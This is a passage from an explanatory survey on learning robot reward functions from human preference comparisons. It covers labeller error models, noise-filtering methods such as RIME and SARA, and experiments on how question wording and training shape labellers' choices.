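Still, both groups were real people, and the features transferred from one group to another. Exploration can also teach the model distinctions that are not obvious from the recorded motion. Gestures of fear and excitement involve very similar joint movements, so a model trained to reconstruct the motion represents them as similar, even though people see them as very different.

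*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, takes the representation as given and uses it to decide which behaviours to show. Its method selects options that are far apart in the representation, so that people can distinguish them, while moving towards behaviours they have ranked highly. In tests with a robot arm handing over objects and a social robot making gestures, non-experts preferred this method to the alternatives. It depends on the representation matching what people perceive, since options that are far apart in the representation may otherwise look the same to the person ranking them.

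### Striking isn't the same as important

Similarity answers and exploration show which differences people notice. The differences that matter for reward may be others. Suppose someone watches three clips of a robot carrying coffee:

| Clip | Speed | Closest distance to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | 30 cm |
| B | Fast | 5 cm |
| C | Slow | 30 cm |

Speed is easy to see, so the person may well group A with B. But if they care only about the laptop's safety, A and C are equally good and B is much worse. The triplet loss will still move the representations of A and B closer together. If enough such answers give A and B the same representation, a reward model built on it must give them the same reward, however many times the person chooses A over B. *SIRL* can have this problem because it keeps the representation fixed while learning the reward.

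When it is unclear whether a person cares about a feature, keeping it in the representation is safer than merging it away. If the representation includes speed and the person turns out not to care about it, later choices can teach the reward model to ignore it. This takes more answers, and causal confusion remains possible in the meantime.

Similarity questions don't refer to a particular task, so people can draw on everything they might care about, including features that the current task ignores. But without a task in mind, they may judge similarity by whatever stands out rather than by what they care about. One could detect features missing from the model's representation by showing people pairs of clips that the model represents almost identically but whose recorded states differ. If people consistently prefer one clip of the pair, the representation lacks something that matters to them.

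When a feature doesn't affect someone's answers, they may not care about it or may have overlooked it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study this ambiguity in demonstrations. If a person's demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances, the person may be indifferent to the laptop or too busy keeping a cup upright to pay attention to it. Their robot identifies the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

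*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to choices between two behaviours. Its preference model multiplies each feature's contribution to the choice by a weight for how much attention the person paid to that feature. If the laptop's weight is zero, choosing a clip that passes close to the laptop no longer counts as evidence that the person doesn't mind this. The robot sets the weights before asking, based on what it assumes the person will attend to. If it wrongly assumes that the person will ignore the laptop, it will discard evidence from a choice that was about the laptop.

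## Can the learning algorithm correct for labellers' mistakes?

Labellers sometimes misread a clip or press the wrong key, which puts wrong answers in the data. Better questions can prevent some of these errors, and the learning algorithm can be designed to compensate for those that remain. It can treat every answer as less reliable, or try to find the wrong ones and discard them. Both approaches work much better on random errors than on errors that depend on what the clips show.

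Take two labellers who each get 20% of their answers wrong. One judges every pair correctly but presses the wrong key a fifth of the time. The other never slips, but always picks the wrong clip when a robot's hand hides the object, and such pairs make up a fifth of the questions. If researchers ask about the same pair several times, the majority answer is right this often:

| Answers per pair | Random slips, any pair | Consistent misjudgement, hand hides the object | Consistent misjudgement, other pairs |
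|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 0% | 100% |

More answers cure the random slips, but they only make the algorithm more certain of the misjudgement.

Random slips distort the estimated reward gaps. If a labeller would choose the better clip 73% of the time without slips, flipping 20% of the answers reduces this to 64%, and the estimated gap falls from 1 to 0.57. An algorithm given the flip rate can correct this by calculating the original 73% from the 64%. Correcting the misjudgements would require information about which pairs the labeller misjudges.

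With only one answer per pair, averaging out labellers' mistakes takes a lot of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons with errors drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Although the errors changed 33.6% of the labels, the results followed the same trend as with error-free labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper hypothesizes that noisy labels need more samples before the trend becomes clear.

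### Labellers with built-in flaws

Early tests with synthetic labellers mostly used one that never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a set of flawed ones, which later studies have used widely. Each starts from a labeller who always picks the higher partial return and changes one thing:

| Synthetic labeller | What changes |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Errors follow the Bradley–Terry model |
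| Mistake | 10% of the answers are wrong, whatever the pair |
| Short-sighted | Later steps in the clip count for more |
| Skip | No answer if both clips have a low partial return |
| Equal | A tie if the partial returns are close |

The short-sighted labeller compares clips by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The last step has full weight and each earlier one has 10% less than the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the total weight. This is the only labeller in the set that consistently misjudges a particular kind of pair, namely one in which the better clip starts well and ends badly.

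Lee and colleagues tested a modernised version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer algorithm, PEBBLE. PEBBLE starts exploring before labellers answer any questions, and recalculates the reward of all its stored behaviour whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well when every answer was correct, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic labellers.

A simulated four-legged walker learned better when the labeller declared some ties and skipped some questions than when the labeller answered every question correctly. The labeller was otherwise the same, so this result fits Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that the crowd's ties helped the early policies. In Tien and colleagues' tests, however, skipping pairs of poor clips made the results worse.

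### Fitting a temperature

An algorithm can adjust for a careless labeller by raising the temperature in the preference model. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates the temperature from a calibration round in which people answer according to a given reward function. The algorithm picks the temperature that makes those answers most probable. If someone chooses the better clip 60% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, the temperature is 1/ln(60/40), or about 2.5.

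Estimating a labeller's temperature, which measures how noisy their answers are, adds little when there is only one labeller and the learned reward can take any scale, because the reward can be scaled to account for the noise. The temperature matters when an algorithm combines answers from several people, or combines comparisons with demonstrations. Suppose the algorithm is deciding whether the first clip's reward is 1 unit higher or 1 unit lower than the second's. An answer in favour of the first clip makes the odds that it is better 2.7 times as high if the labeller's temperature is 1, but only 1.2 times as high if the temperature is 5. Five such answers from the noisier labeller provide as much evidence as one from the other.

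Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming people are more careful than they are does more harm than the opposite mistake. If a labeller mistakenly picks the worse of two behaviours whose rewards differ by 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 27% at a temperature of 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1. At the lower temperature, which assumes a more careful labeller, a single mistake therefore almost rules out the true reward function. Assuming too much carelessness only makes the algorithm slower to reach a conclusion.

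They also tested the method on seven people navigating a coloured grid. Fitting the temperature improved the rewards learned from demonstrations, which people had to give with slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The study therefore gives no direct evidence that fitting helps with human comparisons, although it might on a harder task. Calibration also requires people to adopt a reward function that isn't their own, and many of the van-driving subjects had failed to learn the one they were given.

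Adjusting the temperature can't correct a consistent misjudgement. Raising it moves the predicted percentage towards 50 but never past it, so the clip that the labeller usually picks still gets the higher reward. For the labeller who is fooled by the robot's hand, a single temperature fitted to all the answers would make the algorithm treat the four-fifths of answers that are always right as less reliable, and it would still learn the wrong order for the other fifth.

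Fitting helps with some biases because they are close enough to noise. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated labellers who gave too little weight to rewards late in a clip, fitting substantially improved the learned rewards, but only at levels of bias where an algorithm that knew the exact bias could also recover the reward. Fitting didn't help at all with simulated demonstrators who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

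*Human irrationality* (2021) compared an algorithm that correctly models a person's bias with one that assumes the person makes only random errors. Wrongly assuming random errors did far more harm than the biases did when they were modelled correctly. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. An algorithm that assumes the person considered both rewards will conclude that the nearby one is worth almost as much as the distant one.

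### How wrong can the model of the labeller be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of human choice can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This matters because no such model is exactly right. Their results concern demonstrations, where a person chooses an action in each state. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

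In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any recorded demonstrations and any tolerance, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by less than that tolerance in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only around the recorded actions. In the paper's example, people with one particular kind of reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a minute interval around the recorded one. The recorded action is therefore overwhelming evidence for that kind of reward, but the algorithm doesn't account for this.

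Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the recorded actions. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two clips.

Under a further condition, the error stays bounded. The logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Then

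$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and the right-hand side averages the model's error over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations would identify the reward if the model were right.

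In simulations with short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the assumed model of the demonstrator was small. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a copy of the human play.

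The bound is less reassuring for consistent misjudgements, because these aren't small errors in the model. Suppose that every pair has a gap of 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the labeller chooses the better clip 95% of the time. The average KL divergence from the model is 0.15 for the labeller who slips at random 20% of the time, and 0.65 for the one who always misjudges a fifth of the pairs. If a similar bound held for comparisons, it would allow over four times as much squared error for the second labeller, even though both answer 20% of pairs wrongly.

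### Looking for the wrong answers

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended PEBBLE with a filter for suspect answers. The filter relies on the finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that contradicts what the reward model has learned so far is more likely to be wrong.

Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's actual answer. The filter calculates $-\ln p$, which is 0.05 for an answer that the model gave a 95% chance and 3.0 for one that it gave a 5% chance. The program trains on the answer only if this number is below

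$$\tau=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the trusted answers at the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the filter's scores and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is more tolerant early on, when the model often assigns low probabilities to answers about new kinds of behaviour. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2.2 at the end of training. The program then discards answers to which the model assigned a probability below 11%, except those below 0.1%, which it reverses and uses for training.

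An untrained reward model would be bad at identifying wrong answers from labellers, so Cheng and colleagues first train it to predict the bonus that the agent earns for exploring unfamiliar states. The filter and this pretraining worked much better together than separately on the two-legged Walker when a program flipped 30% of the labels at random. The average return was 431 for PEBBLE, 457 with only the filter, 483 with only the pretraining and 741 with both.

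The filter also helped in other tasks at the same flip rate. When a robot arm had to press a button, the success rate rose from 22% to 80%. However, RIME needed more answers as the errors increased. With half as many answers, its return on the Walker was 493 instead of 741, and its success rate at pressing the button was 39%.

Five students with no knowledge of robotics judged clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers, and did much better than PEBBLE. This is surprising if the disagreements were random errors, since RIME had struggled in other tasks when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Perhaps many of the disagreements were over pairs that were nearly equal, or reflected a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip.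 Cheng and colleagues call for research on how human errors differ from simulated ones.

### Errors that the filter can't see

The filter can detect an error only if the reward model has learned the right pattern from other answers. Suppose labellers get 90% of the answers wrong for pairs in which a hand hides the object. A model that fits these answers will give the wrong answer a 90% chance and the right one a 10% chance. With the threshold of 2.2, the filter then keeps the wrong answers, which score 0.1, and discards the right ones, which score 2.3.

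Errors on close pairs also go undetected, because when the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, either answer has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, well below the threshold.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors of this sort. A program flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, and chose which ones by eight different rules:

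- **Distance:** the two clips have similar states and actions.
- **Encoded distance:** a separately trained network represents the two clips as similar.
- **Magnitude:** the clips differ greatly in one feature, such as the size of the torques at the robot's joints.
- **Uncertainty:** the learned reward gives the two clips almost the same return.
- **Three hybrids:** each combines uncertainty with one of the other three rules above.
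- **Adversarial:** the wrong answer is one that the reward model finds unsurprising, so RIME's filter is likely to miss it.

The experiments used three walking and running tasks (Walker, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Quadruped). Six of the rules, counting random flips, were also run on three robot-arm tasks. At a flip rate of 10%, the rule-based errors led to lower returns than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons on the walking and running tasks, and in all 15 on the robot-arm tasks. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs of each setting, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

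Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE, RUNE (which uses uncertainty about the reward to guide exploration) and SURF (which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs). These are the average returns on HalfCheetah with 40% of the labels flipped:

| Errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Distance | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
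| Encoded distance | 212 | 239 | 323 | 75 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Distance and uncertainty | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Encoded distance and uncertainty | 251 | 344 | 156 | 119 |
| Magnitude and uncertainty | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |

RIME did best with random flips, the errors it was designed for, but learned nothing useful in two of the rows where the errors depended on the reward model's uncertainty. A likely reason is that RIME, unlike PEBBLE, discarded or reversed correct answers that contradicted a pattern it had learned from wrong ones.

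Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. At least one of the three unfiltered methods did so in 45 of 84 combinations of task, rule and flip rate, excluding the adversarial rule, for which they list only RIME's returns. But if all four methods were equally good, at least one of the other three would beat RIME three times in four. PEBBLE is the fairest comparison, because RIME is PEBBLE with a filter and a head start. PEBBLE beat RIME in 18 of 28 combinations on HalfCheetah, but only 8 of 28 on the Walker and 4 of 28 on the Quadruped. The filter therefore often helped even with patterned errors, but it could fail completely.

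The simulated errors may also be harsher than human ones. The uncertainty rule assumes that people have trouble with the same pairs the current reward model is uncertain about, so the errors follow the model's weak points as it learns. For the hybrid of magnitude and uncertainty, the researchers tried several weightings and picked one for each task and flip rate.

Errors that depend on the clips can do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to label pairs from a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest model got 46% of its answers wrong, mostly on pairs of nearly identical images. The policy trained on its labels had an average return of −201, compared with −2,237 when a program flipped the same share of labels at random. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which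 pairs were mislabelled.

### Learning from the preferred clips as a group

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, propose SARA, which learns from labellers' answers without identifying the wrong ones. It puts the preferred clips from all the pairs in one group and the rejected clips in another. A network then learns to represent random subsets of the same group as similar and subsets of different groups as dissimilar. Because the subsets change throughout training, a few misplaced clips have little influence. The reward at each step is the similarity between the behaviour so far and the representation of the whole preferred group.

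Rajaram and colleagues took people's choices between clips of simulated robots and flipped 20% of them at random, leaving out ties. On recordings of a one-legged hopper that was still learning, SARA's score fell only from 84.7 to 82.9, while that of the Preference Transformer, a standard reward model fitted to pairs, fell from 74.5 to 49.8. Dropping the choices with the largest losses raised the Preference Transformer's score to 62.9. Across six sets of recordings with flipped labels, SARA's average advantage over the other methods was 31%, although it wasn't the best on every set.

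The original choices already contained people's own errors, but the added errors were random. If labellers consistently preferred clips in which a hand hides the object, those clips would fill the preferred group, and SARA would learn to reward behaviour that resembles them. SARA also ignores which clips people compared with each other, so a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as preferred, just like an excellent clip that beat a good one.

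### Which kind of error do people make?

Most evidence on correcting labellers' mistakes comes from simulated errors. Crowd labels show how often people disagree with a reference reward, but not how many of those disagreements are random slips. Li and colleagues leave it to future studies with people to measure how often non-experts make errors that depend on the clips.

Asking labellers the same question twice can help to separate random slips from consistent misjudgements. With two possible answers, someone who slips at random 20% of the time will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while someone who always misjudges the same fifth of the pairs will repeat every answer. If labellers disagree with a reference reward much more often than random slips can explain, a higher temperature or a filter for surprising answers won't reliably correct the remaining disagreements.

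## Can wording and training bring choices closer to what the algorithm assumes?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the preference model fixed and try to get people to choose the way it assumes. They want to change how labellers turn their values into a choice, not the values themselves. For example, a labeller who wants a van to make a profitable delivery can compare two routes by the money earned so far or by how well each route sets up the rest of the trip. An algorithm can interpret the choice correctly if its preference model matches the comparison the labeller made.

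Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a designer who could perfectly describe how people choose might still want answers that follow a different rule, because the algorithm would then be easier to run, need fewer answers or come with a theoretical guarantee. Using wording and training to get such answers therefore doesn't assume that people's ordinary choices are mistaken.

Three experiments in the van-driving game each tested one intervention: displaying the number that a rule depends on, teaching people the rule, or changing only the question. Two follow-up experiments used a new game and chance events, respectively. Every experiment had a control group. Fit was measured by accuracy and cross-entropy under the target model. Reward functions were then learned from subsets of the answers to see how often they led to near-optimal driving.

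| Intervention | Target model | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, intervention | Change in cross-entropy | Near-optimal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better (p < 0.01) | More often |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better (p < 0.01) | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Better (p < 0.01) | Less often |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better (p < 0.01) | More often |
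| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better (p < 0.01) | More often |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No clear change | More often |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better (p < 0.05) | More often |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No clear change (p = 0.69) | More often |
| Question, with chance events | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No clear change (p = 0.88) | More often |
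| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No clear change (p = 0.41) | Mixed |

The last column is the researchers' reading of their graphs, without a significance test.

### Displaying the number

While learning the game, all subjects saw the van's score (its partial return) and its "opportunity cost" (its regret). When they compared routes, 39 people saw each route's score, 43 saw its opportunity cost and 42 saw neither. All of them answered "Which shows better behavior?" Nobody told them to use the numbers, but accuracy rose to about 75% in both groups that saw a number.

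A program can display these numbers only if it already knows the reward function, in which case it doesn't need human preferences to learn it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that people readily follow either rule when they don't have to do the calculation.

The effect on the learned reward is harder to judge because the groups compared different mixtures of pairs. Pairs in which one route ended early made up 46% of the pairs for the group that saw scores, 41% for the group that saw opportunity costs and 21% for the control group. The partial return model needs such pairs to learn whether moving costs or earns money, so its better results may partly reflect the mixture of pairs. These pairs may also have raised accuracy, because a route that reaches the destination and earns 50 points is easy to recognise as better.

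### Teaching people a rule

Training doesn't require the program to know the reward during the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of ten people to compare routes by "score so far" and another ten by "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn. Both routes in a pair started in the same place, so the second rule gives the same order as regret. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

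| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −2 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn | 43 | 47 |
| Biggest possible final score | 41 | 44 |

Route A includes a coin but leads away from the destination. A person trained to compare routes by partial return should choose A, while one trained to compare them by regret should choose route B.

Subjects practised calculating the numbers and then judged six pairs without guidance. The researchers told them the rule, worked through an example and gave them six more pairs with feedback. They then warned subjects against using the other rule, for example by telling them not to choose a path because it might lead to a higher score later, and gave them another six pairs with feedback. Each subject then compared 50 pairs on a new map without help.

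Both kinds of training improved the fit. Accuracy rose more for partial return, but the control group already followed regret fairly well, so regret training had less room to improve it. The shared starting point also meant that people didn't have to correct for unequal starting positions, a part of the regret rule that subjects in the earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues had only partly applied.

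The trained groups also answered different questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question. The partial return group, for example, had to say which path had the highest score so far. Answering that takes calculation rather than preference, yet about a quarter of the answers didn't match the rule.

Another possible explanation is that the longer training taught people the game better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the group trained in each model fitted that model better than the other groups did. If one group had merely understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both models best. This is a good argument that the training taught the rules, but better understanding may have contributed too. People trained in regret also fitted the partial return model better than the control group did. And the researchers excluded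 1 of 11 people from the regret group for misunderstanding the game or choosing a disastrous route, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups.

### Why did better-fitting choices produce a worse reward?

The partial return group followed the intended rule, but the reward functions learned from its answers led to near-optimal driving less often than the control group's did. The routes in this experiment consisted of random moves, and one route ended before the other in only 72 of the 500 pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the partial return model needed more of these pairs. They added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, and had a program supply the correct answers. The partial return model then learned near-optimal driving more often from every group's answers, whatever the size of the training set.

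Missing pairs are therefore at least part of the explanation, but the control group judged the same pairs, so they don't alone explain why training made things worse. A likely reason is that untrained people provided information that the partial return rule tells people to ignore. Suppose two routes each lose 2 points, but one heads towards the destination and the other away from it. An untrained person will usually choose the first, and the algorithm will infer that moves towards the destination earn more. This is wrong about the reward, but it gets the van to its destination. A person trained to compare scores will answer "same", and the algorithm will learn nothing about which way to drive. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that the partial return model can learn good rewards from the answers of people trained in regret.

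Better agreement with the preference model therefore does not guarantee a better reward. A designer who trains labellers to ignore everything that happens after a clip ends has to make sure that other clips show those later events.

### Does the training carry over to a new task?

In a real project, the designer doesn't know the task's reward, so they can't give feedback on practice answers. The training would have to use a different task. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule in the van game, then gave them a new game in which a spaceship has to reach the Earth. Players lost 5 points for each move in open space and 15 for each move in an asteroid field, gained 3 for a gold nugget, and lost 100 for the worst ending. Subjects learned these rewards before comparing routes. Each group again had ten people.

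Training in partial return carried over well, but training in regret didn't change how well the answers fitted the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second game. They asked subjects about this on seven-point scales:

| | Trained in partial return | Trained in regret |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty focusing (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
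| Ability to work out the number (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with the rule (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences are statistically significant. However, 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so the survey is better evidence that regret was hard to calculate than that people were exhausted. The control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, since untrained people seem to do something similar without much effort, but they haven't tried it.

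Rewards learned from the regret group's answers nevertheless led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the control group's. It is hard to credit the training with this, because it had no measurable effect on fit. The training may have improved the answers in a way the measures of fit did not detect, or the two groups of ten may have differed by chance.

### Changing only the question

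Rewording the question is by far the cheapest intervention. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people the same preparation and the same pairs, but asked each group a different question:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

They had planned for ten people per group, but for the regret group they couldn't find a tenth who passed the comprehension test before the pool of available subjects might have changed.

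Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return, but by much less than training had. People still took some account of where the van was heading, whichever question they answered. Asking about decision-making made no clear difference, possibly because people already interpret "Which path do you prefer?" as a question about good driving.

Both questions led to better learned rewards than the control question did, so here too the regret group's rewards improved without a measurable improvement in fit.

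In this version of the game, every move had a predictable result, so the experiment couldn't show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. The follow-up added tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either decision can turn out well or badly. Each group of ten people answered one of the control question, the question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last question was meant to make people consider both the reward so far and where the van ended up, including any luck in the tunnel.

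Neither new question significantly improved the fit to the model it was meant to encourage. But "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly improved the fit to regret, which was the decision-making question's target. Accuracy for the decision-making question fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though not significantly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the shift towards regret unintended and don't explain it. It may have happened because the two rules often agree. If neither van enters a tunnel, the rules give the same ranking, so a question that makes people think harder about the rest of the trip could bring their answers closer to both. The shift could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared several groups under several models.

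The results show that designers can't tell from a question's wording what effect it will have, but they don't show that wording can make people separate good decisions from good luck. The researchers had chosen the two questions for the original experiment by ranking a shortlist and voting. For the regret question, they rejected one version that replaced "reflects" with "shows" and another that asked which path an expert would be more likely to take. Nobody has tested whether either would have worked better.

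### Naming the feature to judge

Instructions can also direct people to a particular feature of the behaviour. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot carrying coffee tells the labeller which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance from a laptop, and asks them to focus on it. The preference model described earlier then uses only this feature, so the instruction and the model change together.

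Twelve people tried the method with and without an instruction naming the uncertain feature. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. They were given four goals, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop. The instruction significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

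Some participants felt constrained by having to judge one feature at a time. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without being told which to focus on.

In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The method can't learn from answers about the laptop alone how much extra distance from it is worth a tilted mug. It also limits the total size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others shrank. The researchers suggest widening the instruction to include other features as the uncertainty about the first one falls, but they haven't tested this. In the study with people, the instruction always named the right feature, but a real robot might name the wrong one.

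### Can ten people show that it works?

The size of the effects in the driving experiments is uncertain because most groups had only nine or ten people. The significance tests treat hundreds of individual answers as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. A few unusual people are unlikely to explain the rise in accuracy from 54% to 76% with training in partial return. They could more easily explain the rise from 55% to 65% with the question about immediate outcomes.

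The results for learned rewards are even less certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided the same answers into training sets in ten ways. This shows how much the result depends on which answers are selected, but not how much it would change with ten new people.

The grid world also makes the rules unusually easy to follow. Every route lasted at most three moves, and each cell had a known effect on the score, so people could work out the total by adding a few small numbers. A person watching a drone fly for a second has no such numbers to add. To judge the drone by regret, they would also have to know how well it could have flown. Questions about "decision-making" or "immediate outcomes" are easy to transfer to such a task, but these interventions have the weakest evidence.

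### Correcting an error or imposing a convention?

Training can correct labellers who misunderstand the question or add up a score wrongly. But a person who chooses the lower-scoring route because it leads somewhere better hasn't made a mistake, and teaching them to choose by score replaces one reasonable way of answering with another. In the example above, people trained to use one rule will disagree about routes A and B with people trained to use the other, even if they all want the same thing.

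This kind of convention is harmless as long as labellers follow it and the algorithm interprets their answers accordingly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under more than one rule. With a lottery, for example, people who judge by partial return can show that winning is better than losing, while those who judge by regret can show that buying a ticket is a bad decision. The two sets of answers together contain more information than either alone.

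Researchers were giving labellers such conventions long before this study. In early work on Atari games, labellers were told to judge only what happened in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Such an instruction makes the usual preference model more accurate, but it also limits what people may express. For example, someone who follows it can't object to a car that is about to crash when the clip ends.

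Labellers may also follow a convention they don't accept. In the first training experiment, people trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. The partial return group's answers still fitted the partial return model much better than the control group's did, so a designer looking only at the answers couldn't tell that the group didn't fully agree with the rule.

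The researchers assumed, but did not show, that the training changes only how people express their reward. They had given everyone a reward function and excluded people who hadn't learned it. When people judge by their own values, a long lesson in counting the score so far might also change what they care about. One could test this by training two groups in different rules without teaching them a reward, then learning a reward from each group's answers with the matching preference model. If the training changes only how people express their reward, the two learned rewards should lead to similar behaviour, provided the pairs contain enough information for both models. People could also compare the resulting behaviours to check that the algorithm has learned what they want.

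Whether a convention is acceptable depends partly on why the designer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people who judge language model output. They may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Training labellers until they match the designers' answers suits the first role but is riskier for the other two, because it may remove the judgements the designers wanted to collect. Coyne adds that the wording of a question can favour one role over another. By this reasoning, a designer who asks "Which path reflects better decision-making?" is using the labeller as a source of evidence about driving, while one who asks "Which path do you prefer?" is leaving the decision to the labeller.

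D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that training language models on people's choices is partly survey research and partly content moderation, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers to determine what the system is allowed to do. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including construct validity, meaning that a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay from CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, makes a similar criticism and adds that the preference model may distort what people meant, even after developers have told them what their preferences should mean.

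Booth also co-wrote the driving study, and the two papers are compatible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe people's choices as survey measurements and cite earlier findings that people change their answers when they believe they are training a machine. If every question influences the answers, even "Which path do you prefer?" is not neutral. Designers can still choose the wording openly, test it on a small group first and report exactly what labellers saw.

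A common check in survey research is to ask the same question in different words. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose this check for ratings of text because people often form a preference only when asked. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. But asking about "immediate outcomes" is not equivalent to asking about "decision-making", so a person with stable preferences could answer the two differently. The check would have to compare wordings that should mean the same thing, such as "shows better decision-making" and "reflects better decision-making".

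Consistent answers wouldn't show that labellers understood the question as the designer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Similarly, a labeller who always takes "better" to mean "closer to the destination" would pass every consistency test while following a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes. Researchers could discover this only by asking labellers how they interpreted the question, or by including pairs for which the possible interpretations give different answers.

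## Which ways of presenting and pairing behaviours reduce error?

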